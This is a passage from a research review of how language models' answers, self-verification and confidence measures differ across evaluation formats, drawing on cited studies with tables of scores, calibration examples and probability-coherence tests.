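The remaining reason a model can do better with a list is that it recognizes an answer it couldn't produce. Higher multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of this, because guessing raises them too. If GPT-5-mini guessed among the four options whenever it would fail the open question, its score would rise from 86% to about 89%. Its observed score with options is 91%. The other four larger models in the medical study score at most a point above what guessing predicts. Eleven frontier models averaged 51% on open GPQA questions,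 which guessing would raise to 63%, and they averaged 66% with options. Recognition may add a few points, but guessing could account for most of the average gain.

Averages can hide the effect of recognition if the options help on some questions and hurt on others. Li and colleagues compared the two formats question by question on 100 of the infant-care items, with human graders marking the free answers. All three models did better with options, and many of the questions they got right with options were ones they had got wrong in their own words. The correlation between success in the two formats was 0.39 for GPT-4, 0.70 for GPT-3.5 and 0.33 for ChatGLM-6B, all of which Li and colleagues describe as remarkably low.

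That description is too strong for GPT-3.5, because guessing alone can lower the correlation. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest from four options would have a correlation of 0.77 between the formats, even though it uses the same knowledge in both. The correlations for GPT-4 and ChatGLM-6B are low enough to need another explanation. Position effects and real recognition of the correct option are both possible explanations.

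The reversed questions used by Calderon and colleagues are better evidence, because providing a list of options closed the gap between them and the direct questions. The chance of a lucky guess is the same for both kinds of question, so guessing alone can't explain why the gap closed.

### Reading the model's choice

Researchers can identify a model's choice by taking the most probable label straight after the prompt or by reading the answer out of its written response. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with human judgment. Eight instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from a corrected version of MMLU, and four annotators read 1,000 responses to decide which option the model had chosen in each.

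Different methods of extracting a model's answer can give different results for the same response. In one illustration, a model asked what a desert environment is like begins "A desert environment is characterized by" and eventually chooses option C. The first-token method records A, probably because the sentence opens with the article "A". A pattern search finds no answer, and a human reader records C.

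When the prompt didn't specify how to reply, the first-token method agreed with human readers at a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If answers are spread evenly over four labels, the method and the readers differed on roughly one response in five. Average accuracy was still similar, at 58% from first tokens and 60% from a language model trained to extract answers, so two scoring methods can give similar totals while crediting the model with different answers. Instructing the model to reply in a fixed form raised the agreement to 0.94.

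Extraction rules can also change a study's conclusion. When the prompt told the models to reason step by step, the pattern search found no answer in about 8% of responses and gave an accuracy of 57.6%. It gave 57.7% for short replies in a fixed form, so reasoning appeared not to help. The extraction model gave 60.3% with reasoning and 58.0% without, a gain of 2.3 points. However, even the best extraction model agreed less well with the human readers on responses that contained reasoning.

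Missed answers and the model's own slips both lower multiple-choice scores relative to free generation. The annotators found responses whose reasoning supported one option but whose last line named another, and responses that gave the wrong letter for the option they quoted. Whether these count as wrong depends on whether the researcher is testing knowledge or the ability to follow the format.

### Two proposed remedies

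One response is to stop showing the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes letting the model answer freely, then having another language model check the response against a reference answer. The researchers report that multiple choice agrees poorly with human grading, as does grading by a language model without a reference answer. They also found that some models' rankings changed significantly when answer matching replaced multiple choice.

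Answer matching removes the shortcuts that a list provides, but the grader then has to decide what counts as the same answer. In Cocchieri and colleagues' medical study, a language model matched each open answer to an option. In one case, GPT-5-mini recommended olopatadine eye drops, and the grader matched this to ketotifen, a different drug of the same type. That is reasonable, but the grader did some of the choosing that GPT-5-mini would otherwise have had to do. Such matches probably helped the smaller models most, since they had the most trouble with lists.

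If an answer matched no option, a stronger model decided whether it was valid. This affected at most 10% of answers in each set. A medical expert checked 200 of those decisions and judged 81% of them correct and 7% partly acceptable, so mistakes could shift a score by only about one point. Accepting valid answers that were not among the options could raise the open scores by more, and it affects only those scores. Some of the smaller models' 5-to-12-point advantage on open questions is therefore probably due to the grading. It is harder to explain the direction of the difference this way, because the larger models were graded the same way and did worse on the open questions.

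Lee and colleagues keep the options and choose the format separately for each question, using a small classifier trained to predict whether a model would do better with option labels or with cloze scoring. When people supplied the training labels, using rules about sentence structure, accuracy was 17 points lower on OpenBookQA and 8 points lower on MMLU than with the better format used for every question. When the training labels came from each model's own results, average accuracy rose by 6 to 7 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, a test in which the model picks one of two words to fill a blank.

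The largest gains are too large to be the effect of format alone. Qwen3 0.6B scored at most 53% on WinoGrande in either format, hardly better than guessing, but 81% when the classifier chose the format. The much larger Qwen3 8B reached only 71% with the same method. WinoGrande questions have two options, so whenever the two formats give different answers, one of them must be right, and a classifier that picks the right format has in effect picked the right answer.

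The classifier could have had information about the answers in two ways. Lee and colleagues list the index of the answer among its inputs, and if this is the correct answer's index, the classifier has seen the solution. It also trained on questions from the same test and may have learned to solve them itself. On SocialIQA, a test left out of its training, the average gain was less than a tenth of a point. The result shows that models handle some questions better in one format, but not that a classifier can identify those questions without information about their answers.

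### Knowledge and the task of choosing

Synonyms, labels, positions and extraction errors can all produce a wrong result on a list of options even when the model has the right answer available. These problems affect only how the model chooses an option or how researchers read its choice, and they fit the answering-stage account.

Elimination and answering without the question use knowledge, but it may not be knowledge of the fact being tested. A model can reject three wrong treatments or guess the topic from the options without knowing the right treatment. Recognition concerns the fact itself. The unequal-access account predicts recognition, since a listed answer could cue the model to retrieve a stored fact. But a model with only partial knowledge could also pick an answer it couldn't produce, so recognition alone doesn't show that the fact was fully stored.

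The smaller medical models' results are harder to explain. These models answered many open questions correctly but then failed when the correct answer was among the options, so missing facts were not the cause. The wrong options may have biased the choice after the model had retrieved the fact, or they may have cued other facts and disrupted retrieval itself, which would fit the unequal-access account. The scores are compatible with both explanations, and neither requires a second store of knowledge.

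## Why do models disagree with their own answers when asked to check them?

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) report in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered 15 to "what is 7+8" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". A list of options can't explain this contradiction, since neither prompt contained one, and neither can differences in wording, because the model was judging the same answer it had given.

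### Scoring a model against itself

How often a model labels its own answers correct is not a valid measure of self-agreement, because a model that labels every answer correct scores 100%, even if it writes its answers at random.

Li and colleagues make the expected verdict unpredictable by varying, for some tasks, whether the model has to produce a correct or an incorrect answer. In their example, a model writes 80,167 as the correct answer to 89,541 − 9,374 and 98,815 as an incorrect one. It is then shown the problem with one of these answers and asked whether the computation is true or false. The model agrees with itself if it answers "True" for the answer it wrote as correct or "False" for the one it wrote as incorrect.

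Other tasks vary the order of two options. Asked for Bruce Willis's real first name, the model gives "Walter" as its correct answer and "John" as a misleading one. It then sees both names as options A and B, in random order, and picks one. With these variations, a model that always says "True" or always picks A scores 50%. Generator–validator consistency is the share of items on which the model's verdict matches what it was asked to produce.

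This score measures whether the verdict matches the request, not whether it is correct. A model that gets a sum wrong and then rejects its result is counted as inconsistent, even though its verdict is right, while a model that gives a wrong date and then endorses it is counted as consistent. High consistency can therefore go with low accuracy, as one of the study's experiments shows. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained Alpaca-30B, an open model, on pairs of its answers and verdicts that agreed, without telling it which were correct. Its consistency on factual questions rose from 80% to 96%, but the accuracy of its written answers rose only from 66% to 68%.

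The best-known result from this work is that GPT-4 agreed with itself only 76% of the time. That figure is an average over five tasks, and only one of them tests factual knowledge. These are the scores from June 2023:

| Task | How the model checks | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Picks one of two answers | 90% | 95% |
| Rewriting a text in a given style | Picks one of two texts | 93% | 94% |
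| Addition and subtraction | Says true or false | 68% | 76% |
| Changing one number to reach a target sum | Says true or false | 66% | 62% |
| Writing in line with a persona | Picks one of two personas | 80% | 52% |
| Average | | 79% | 76% |

On factual questions, GPT-4 disagreed with its own answers about one time in twenty. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was better at checking facts than arithmetic, because the two checks had different formats. The factual check was a multiple-choice question with two options, and the model had written the wrong one. The arithmetic check was true/false, so the model had nothing to compare the answer with. Format can't explain all the differences between tasks, since GPT-4 was close to chance on the persona task even with two options. But we can't tell from these scores how often GPT-4 would have rejected its own factual answers if asked about them one at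 a time.

### Agreement beyond the top answer

A model also has some probability on answers it doesn't give, and its verdicts on those can be inconsistent too. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, argue that a consistent model should score all the candidate answers alike in both formats. They calculate two scores for each pair of a question and a candidate answer:

generator score = log [ p / (1 − p) ], where p is the probability of the answer's first token after the open question

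validator score = log [ P(Yes) / P(No) ], after a question such as "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?"

They then measure the correlation between the two scores, where 1 means the scores rise together in a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relation. Part of this correlation comes from both scores being higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so they also calculate it among right answers alone. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, before and after the training that Rodriguez and colleagues propose.

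| Task | Answers compared | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories (a bee is an insect) | All | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Categories | Right answers only | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Synonyms in context | All | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Synonyms in context | Right answers only | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Last word of a passage | Right answers only | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Trivia questions | Right answers only | 0.19 | 0.57 |

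The correlation is 0.19, so knowing how readily the model produces a correct trivia answer helps a researcher very little in predicting how readily it accepts that answer.

Some of this disagreement may be harmless. Gemma answers that poodles are mammals, but gives "mammal" a low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". A person who knows that poodles are mammals would also choose "dog", because it finishes the sentence better. Other wordings compete for probability here, as they do in cloze scoring. The olive example is harder to explain this way, because "fruit" is the most likely word after "Olives are a kind of", yet the model answers no when asked whether olives are fruit.

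The training shows the model pairs of yes/no questions and raises the probability of "Yes" on the one whose answer has the higher generator probability. It raised the correlations by 0.32 on average across three small models. For categories, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.93 even on words that were absent from training. If verification used a separate store of facts about categories, training on one set of words should have done little for another. Verification therefore probably had access to much of the same information as generation but used it differently. This is only modest evidence against the separate-stores account, because the training could also have taught the model a general habit, such as saying yes to common words.

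Raising agreement sometimes reduced accuracy. On trivia, the share of right answers whose first token was among Gemma's 100 most likely tokens fell from 89% to 45%, and the share of right answers that Gemma accepted when asked fell from 64% to 40%. The two Llama models lost little accuracy as generators. All three models had only two or three billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how closely the two scores agree in larger models.

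### The gap in frontier models

Flagship models of early 2026 still verified some facts that they couldn't produce. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, final scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery from 2002 to 2024. People write a lot about the first, less about the second and very little about the third. For each fact, the model answered one open question and judged two claims, one true and one false. The false claims changed the index value by up to 2%, the game score by 1 to 10 points, or two of the five main lottery numbers.

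The gap between verification and generation depended on how much people had written about a fact. With very little coverage, the models could neither produce nor verify it. With more coverage they could verify it but often not produce it, and with a lot of coverage they could do both. The models reached this last stage for earlier years with stock prices than with basketball scores, and never fully reached it with lottery numbers. A lottery draw is harder to state exactly than a single index value, so comparing topics mixes the effect of coverage with that of difficulty. Comparing years within one topic separates the two effects better and shows the same order. In Davidson and colleagues' training experiments, open models also learned to verify invented facts before they could produce them.

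When asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When asked to judge proposed scores, it accepted 80% of true ones and rejected 88% of false ones. Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with an argument between Alice, who remembers a score correctly, and Bob, who doesn't. If they ask the model to judge both claims, it accepts only Alice's 70% of the time, only Bob's 2.4%, both 10%, and neither 17.6%.

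Those four percentages are products of the acceptance and rejection rates. For example, 70% is 0.80 × 0.88, and 2.4% is 0.20 × 0.12. Multiplying the rates assumes that the model's mistakes on the true claim are independent of its mistakes on the false one. That is unlikely, since a model that knows a game well should get both claims right. Without the assumption, Alice could win anywhere from 68% to 80% of the time and Bob from 0% to 12%. Asking about both claims still helps Alice, but 2.4% is only a rough estimate of how often the model sides with Bob.

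The rejection rate also depends on how the researchers build the false claims. Davidson and colleagues found that, for the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of songs, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rejected a wrong song less often if it had held the same rank in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten. In a regression that controlled for the year, the odds of a correct rejection were roughly 40% lower for songs from nearby weeks.

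### How much of the gap is guessing?

Guessing raises verification scores even more than multiple-choice scores, because verification has only two possible answers. A model that knows 46% of the facts and guesses on the rest will get 73% of the true/false questions right on average. The table gives Davidson and colleagues' results for each model at low reasoning effort, averaged over the three topics. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of facts a model would have to know to reach its verification score if it guessed on the rest.

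| Model | Produces the answer | Accepts true claims | Rejects false claims | Verification average | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | Below zero |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 34% |

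For every model except nano, the corrected score is within 4 points of the share of answers the model could produce, so on average guessing alone would produce a gap about this large. Davidson and colleagues define a measure that subtracts chance, but they compare model sizes using the uncorrected gap. That gap widens as models get smaller, from 28 to 39 points in the GPT family and from 18 to 31 in the Gemini family. Smaller models know fewer facts and guess more, so the uncorrected gap would widen even if verification had no real advantage at any size.

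The nano model is an extreme case. It produced no correct answers and verified claims worse than chance, which left a 39-point gap. It refused most open questions about the less covered topics, but no model refused to judge a claim, so some of the difference between formats comes from whether the model attempts an answer. The nano model's verification score also raises a doubt about the correction, because a model that guessed should score about 50%. Davidson and colleagues asked about each claim twice, once whether it was correct and once whether it was incorrect. If contradictory verdicts counted as errors, guessing would score below 50%, and the real advantage of verification would be larger than the table suggests.

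Averages can also hide an advantage for verification on some facts. For the NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4's verification average was 84%, or 68% after correcting for guessing, but it could produce only 50% of the scores. Since the overall figures almost match, it must have done worse than the correction predicts on other facts. The extra 18 points could come from scores that the model recognizes but can't recall, or from partial knowledge. A model that only remembers that the home team won easily can reject some false scores and accept many true ones, but it will rarely produce the exact score.

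### Why checking can be easier than answering

Davidson and colleagues point out that a verdict is a choice among a few tokens, while a written answer is a sequence in which every token adds a chance of error. A formal result makes the difference more precise. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, study reward models, which score answers so that developers can train a language model to give better ones. One kind takes its score from the language model's own probabilities, before and after training:

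reward(*y*) = β log [ P(*y* | *x*) / P₀(*y* | *x*) ]

Razin and colleagues call a model a verifier with margin δ if every correct answer gets a reward at least δ higher than every wrong answer. They prove that a model can meet this condition even if training multiplies the total probability of correct answers by no more than exp(δ/β), where β is a fixed positive number.

For example, suppose β is 1 and δ is log 2, so the factor is 2, and the model originally had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer. After training, that chance may be only two in a billion. The reward separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, because every correct answer has doubled in probability and no wrong answer has become more likely. But when asked to write an answer, the model will still almost never write a correct one.

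Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, to prefer correct routes to incorrect ones. On networks it had not seen, the model gave the correct route the higher reward 99.3% of the time, but it never wrote a correct route.

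The proof concerns rewards calculated from probabilities, and a true/false prompt may work differently inside a model. Answering a factual question also doesn't involve searching through possible routes. Still, the result matters for the separate-stores account because the same probabilities support both generation and verification. To generate the right answer, a model must find it more probable than its rivals, but to verify it, the question only needs to have raised its probability more than theirs. In the invented example about Australia's capital, Sydney was more probable, but the question had raised Canberra's probability more. A model with those probabilities would write "Sydney" and could still pick "Canberra" as the better answer, without storing the fact twice.

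A test on well-known facts can miss this kind of gap. An earlier study, *Mind the Gap* (2025), found no gap for the Qwen-2 model on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the model had seen enough about those facts to do well at both tasks. This explanation fits their results by coverage, but it is hard to confirm without knowing how often each fact appeared in Qwen's training data.

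### Leaning toward yes or no

Checking can also be harder than answering, because a model's preference for one of the two verdict words can affect its verdict. Most of the frontier models accepted true claims more often than they rejected false ones, a difference that Davidson and colleagues call an affirmation bias. The difference was 18 points for GPT 5.4 and essentially zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

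This yes-saying was most common where the models knew least. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false claim on 3% of stock prices, 17% of basketball scores and 40% of lottery draws. Both rejected the same true claim on less than 1%, 2% and 8%. Much of the yes-saying therefore probably comes from models defaulting to "True" when they fail to retrieve the answer. It doesn't show that a model holds different beliefs when writing an answer and when judging one.

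More reasoning didn't remove this default from the OpenAI models. The table compares verdicts at the low and medium settings for reasoning effort.

| Model | Accepts true claims, low → medium | Rejects false claims, low → medium |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 82% → 90% | 64% → 61% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 71% → 91% | 54% → 43% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 49% → 69% | 29% → 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% → 86% | 83% → 84% |
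| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% → 90% | 75% → 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 78% → 63% | 56% → 63% |

With more effort, the OpenAI models accepted more true claims and more false ones. If a researcher tested GPT 5.4 mini only on true claims, it would seem to have improved by 20 points, but its average over both kinds rose by only 4. The smallest Gemini model instead lost its bias, mostly because it accepted fewer true claims.

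The extra reasoning effort hardly changed how many answers the models could produce. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped models recall many facts they couldn't state directly, but they compared reasoning with no reasoning, while the models here could already reason a little at the low setting. Old basketball scores and lottery numbers also give a model few related facts to reason from.

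Other models tend to say no when asked whether an answer is correct. Song and colleagues gave five models from 2024 or earlier short deduction puzzles with all the necessary facts in the prompt, so missing knowledge can't explain the errors. GPT-3.5 solved 53% of the puzzles when it answered in its own words. When asked whether a proposed answer was right, it accepted only 16% of correct answers and rejected 93% of wrong ones. Gemma 7B did the opposite, accepting 99% of correct answers and rejecting only 19% of wrong ones. When Song and colleagues phrased the proposed answer as a statement instead of a question, GPT-3.5 accepted 67% of correct answers. The puzzles were the same, so the change must come from how the model responded to the prompt. This strongly supports the answering-stage account, at least for these models and tasks.

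### Judging before solving

Some verdicts are wrong because the model gives them before writing out any working, and it can't delete them later. On a problem with several steps, a first word such as "False" may be little more than a guess. Gemma 7B, which accepted nearly every correct proposal on the mathematics problems, had fully correct working on only 57% of them.

The clearest effect of Song and colleagues' instruction to solve the problem first was that the prompt's choice of words no longer mattered to GPT-3.5's judgments. When the proposed answer to a mathematics problem was correct, the model accepted it 76% of the time if the prompt asked for "True or False" and 49% if it asked for "Yes or No". When also told to solve the problem first, it accepted the correct answer 80% of the time with either pair of words.

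The instruction also reduced Gemma's preference for "True" on these problems. When the prompt put the proposal as a question, the difference between Gemma's accuracy on correct and incorrect proposals fell from 88 points to 13. When the prompt put it as a statement, the difference fell only from 70 points to 60, and on the deduction puzzles it rose from 83 to 99. Answering too early therefore can't be the only reason Gemma preferred "True".

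The frontier models also often leaned toward yes, even though they could reason before giving a verdict. Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning suggests why. When asked whether a set of lottery numbers from August 2002 was incorrect, it noted that it had no database to consult, reasoned that statements like this in prompts usually come from real data, and accepted the numbers. In another case, it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably made up to test it. In both cases, the model could not recall the draw, so it judged where the prompt had come from.

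## Do a model's probabilities agree with its answers?

A model that puts 51% probability on "True" gives the same verdict as one that puts 99% on it, so the probabilities could show whether conflicting answers come from a near tie or from two firm judgments. But a model's confidence in an answer could be measured in several ways, and the results often differ.

### Four measures of confidence

The invented model in the Australian example gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.25 and put 0.40 on continuations other than the four listed cities. Suppose that 0.35 of that 0.40 was on longer answers that name Canberra, such as "The capital is Canberra". The model's confidence in Canberra could then take these values:

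| Measure | How a researcher gets it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Multiply the probabilities of the tokens in "Canberra" after the question | 25% |
| Sampling frequency | Ask ten times with random sampling and count the answers that mean Canberra | 6 in 10, or 60% |
| P(True) | Show the model "Canberra" and read the probability of "True" | 80% |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write a percentage | 95% |

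These values measure different things, so they can differ without any of them being wrong. Token probability measures how likely the model is to write those exact words, while sampling frequency measures how often it gives that answer in any words. With enough samples, the frequency approaches 0.25 + 0.35, or 60%, but only if the count groups answers by meaning. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that exact string matching would make a model look less consistent than it is. P(True) and stated confidence both estimate how likely the answer is to be right, and that estimate may be higher than the sampling frequency when "Canberra" is already in the model's context.

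An answer's token probability depends on its wording because other phrasings of the same answer take a share of the probability, an effect called surface form competition. It also depends on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, and scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities to avoid penalizing long answers. The average score was 0.149 after the plain question and "Answer:", and 0.732 for the same answers after a prompt that asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

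Part of this rise comes from the experiment's design. The models wrote the answers under the longer prompt with greedy decoding, so the answers consisted of tokens that were likely under that prompt. When Kim and Kang tested answers written under a different instruction, those answers scored 0.187 lower after the longer prompt, a much smaller change than the 0.583 rise. Most of the difference between the prompts appeared once the instruction asked for only a short guess. This is probably because a plain question leaves the model free to start a full sentence, while a request for a short guess moves probability onto the bare name.

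### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Here are 100 invented answers, grouped by confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0 points |
| 30% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 10 points |

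The expected calibration error is the average difference weighted by the number of answers in each group, or (40 × 15 + 30 × 0 + 30 × 10) / 100 = 9 points.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The model in the table is right 60 times in 100, so if it gave every answer 60% confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help find mistakes. Researchers therefore also use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The AUROC is 0.66 for the answers in the table and 0.50 for a model that always gives 60%.

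Kim and Kang's results show why both scores are needed. The average calibration error of the token probabilities was about 31 points after either prompt, but the probabilities were usually too low after the plain question and always too high on average after the longer prompt. Their ranking score rose from 0.57 after the plain question to 0.76 after the longer prompt. Stated confidence had a ranking score of 0.70, so it did better than token probability after the plain question and worse after the longer prompt.

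When models state their confidence, they tend to write a few round values, which makes it hard to set a cutoff for rejecting doubtful answers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes calculating a continuous value from the probabilities of the digits the model writes. In one comparison, reaching 98% accuracy on the remaining examples required rejecting 28% of examples with this method and 40% with coarser values.

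The spelling of an answer also affects stated confidence. When Kim and Kang gave the models correct answers to trivia questions, the models stated 11 points more confidence in the reference spelling than in another accepted spelling. This was larger than the 6-point difference, across the tests, between a correct answer and another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question, though the two comparisons used different sets of questions.

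### Do the probabilities add up?

Measuring calibration requires knowing the correct answers, but checking coherence does not. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to one. The probabilities of mutually exclusive answers should sum to at most one, and to exactly one if one of them must be right. A model that gives 0.7 to Canberra and 0.5 to Sydney as the capital of Australia must be too confident in at least one of them. Probabilities of 0.1 for Canberra and 0.9 for Sydney would be coherent but inaccurate.

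Li, He and Li (2026) tested these conditions in *Beyond Calibration* on 160 items. Each item had three possible labels, for example that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. They tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, without written reasoning, and measured its confidence from the first token of its answer and from a probability it wrote. They also tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text.

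| Measure | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 196 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 1.05 | 10 pairs | 47 pairs |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 1 pair | 31 pairs |

Qwen leaned toward "no" by one measure and toward "yes" by the other, on the same questions. Li and colleagues conclude that part of the incoherence comes from how it was measured rather than from the model's underlying judgment. Random variation can't explain the result, because repeating a request changed the first-token probabilities very little. Near ties can't explain it either, because the sums were about as far from one when Qwen was confident about the label as when it wasn't. The prompt contained all the necessary text, so the model had little to recall. This fits the answering-stage account, with a bias that depends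 on how the model responds.

The study has no control for ordinary rewording. Qwen gave different probabilities to "not X" and "either Y or Z", which mean the same thing here, with an average difference of 0.106. Some of the apparent trouble with negation may therefore be sensitivity to any change in wording.

When the models were asked a separate yes/no question about each of the three labels, their first-token probabilities for the labels summed to 0.71 on average for Qwen and 1.14 for Jev. When the models instead chose among the labels in a single question, each label's probability differed from its yes/no probability by an average of 0.13 for Qwen and 0.09 for Jev. Rescaling the yes/no probabilities to sum to one reduced Qwen's difference only to 0.085 and slightly increased Jev's, so the models must also have weighted the labels differently in the two formats.

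Incoherence in a model's probabilities can be measured by the profit it would guarantee a bettor. For the label "entailment", Qwen gave an average first-token probability of 0.11 to the claim that it applied and 0.42 to the claim that it didn't. If bets on the two claims were sold at those prices, each paying 1 if the claim was true, a bettor could buy both for 0.53 and be certain of collecting 1. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used the largest guaranteed profit to measure incoherence in forecasts of events based on stock returns. They found that it grew when the events had richer logical relationships, and that irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. Irrelevant details can therefore disturb a model's probabilities even when the format stays the same.

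Frontier models that reason before answering can pass the simpler checks and fail a harder one. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The model has to judge from the evidence whether one source, the Gazette, is careful or careless. The correct probabilities are 0.258 that it is careful, 0.114 that the plant closes if it is careful, and 0.374 that the plant closes if it is careless. The probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer for closure with the one calculated from its other three answers.

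For every model, probabilities that should sum to one typically summed to within 0.02 of it. Direct and calculated answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The differences were larger for other models, especially when the prompt described the evidence in words such as "usually" and the claim had several parts. On those items, Claude Haiku 5.5's average difference was large enough to turn a 50% answer into 69%.

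Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, which helps separate noise from bias. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average difference between direct and calculated answers. GLM's differences mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers should reduce them. Gemini's tended to persist across wordings, so averaging would not remove them. More reasoning on the same question had no measurable effect on coherence. In every model, larger differences went with less accurate direct answers. This is partly inevitable, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

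### Asking for a judgment or reading a probability

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared two methods on grammar and word choice, asking a model for a judgment and measuring its probabilities. For example, a researcher can give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. If a model could report its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same probabilities.

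Hu and Levy tested six models and found that the models' probabilities did not consistently agree with their answers. Measuring the probabilities directly generally worked as well as asking the model or better, and the two methods agreed less as the task moved further from predicting the next word. They conclude that a model that misjudges a sentence when asked may still have the grammatical knowledge. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and grammar is closer to next-word prediction than most facts are, so the advantage of direct measurement may not carry over to factual questions.

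P(True) combines the two methods, because the researcher asks for a judgment and reads a probability. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested it on Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. The prompt showed a question, a proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The largest model was well calibrated on answers taken from multiple-choice tests but had more trouble with answers it had written itself. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50%, whether the answer was right or wrong.

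Solved examples improved calibration much more than they improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. This suggests that the model already had much of the information and learned from the examples how to turn it into a probability. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, especially on short questions. P(True) can then reflect some of the information in sampling frequency.

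### When is a self-check worth having?

Asking a model to check its answer is useful only if the check adds information beyond the probabilities already available from answering. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether it does on five small open models. Each model scored every answer option by the total log-probability of its text and by the average per token, then judged the option with the highest average. The table gives ranking scores for three of the models on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

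| Model | Test | Average per token | Total | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Phi-2 | ARC-Challenge | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Phi-2 | TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | ARC-Challenge | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

P(True) worked well on science questions for the Qwen models and Phi-2. On misconceptions, it did worse than the total score for every model, and TinyLlama usually gave its wrong answers a higher P(True) than its right ones. A model that has learned a misconception may be as likely to endorse it as to choose it, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure that this is the cause.

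The gains on ARC-Challenge also look larger than they are. The average per token was a poor way to choose answers, and some of P(True)'s gain came from detecting the resulting errors. When Qwen2.5-7B answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, its error rate was 36% using the average, 15% using the total, and 12% using P(True). Phalod also found cases in which P(True) ranked answers better but was less well calibrated.

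### Comparing true and false framings

A model can also give evidence about a claim without judging it. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measure how likely the model is to write the claim after a prompt that introduces a true statement and after one that introduces a false statement:

evidence = log P(claim | "true" prompt) − log P(claim | "false" prompt)

confidence = σ(evidence + log [ share of true claims / share of false claims ])

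The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The effect of rare words largely cancels out, as it does with the neutral prompt in cloze scoring.

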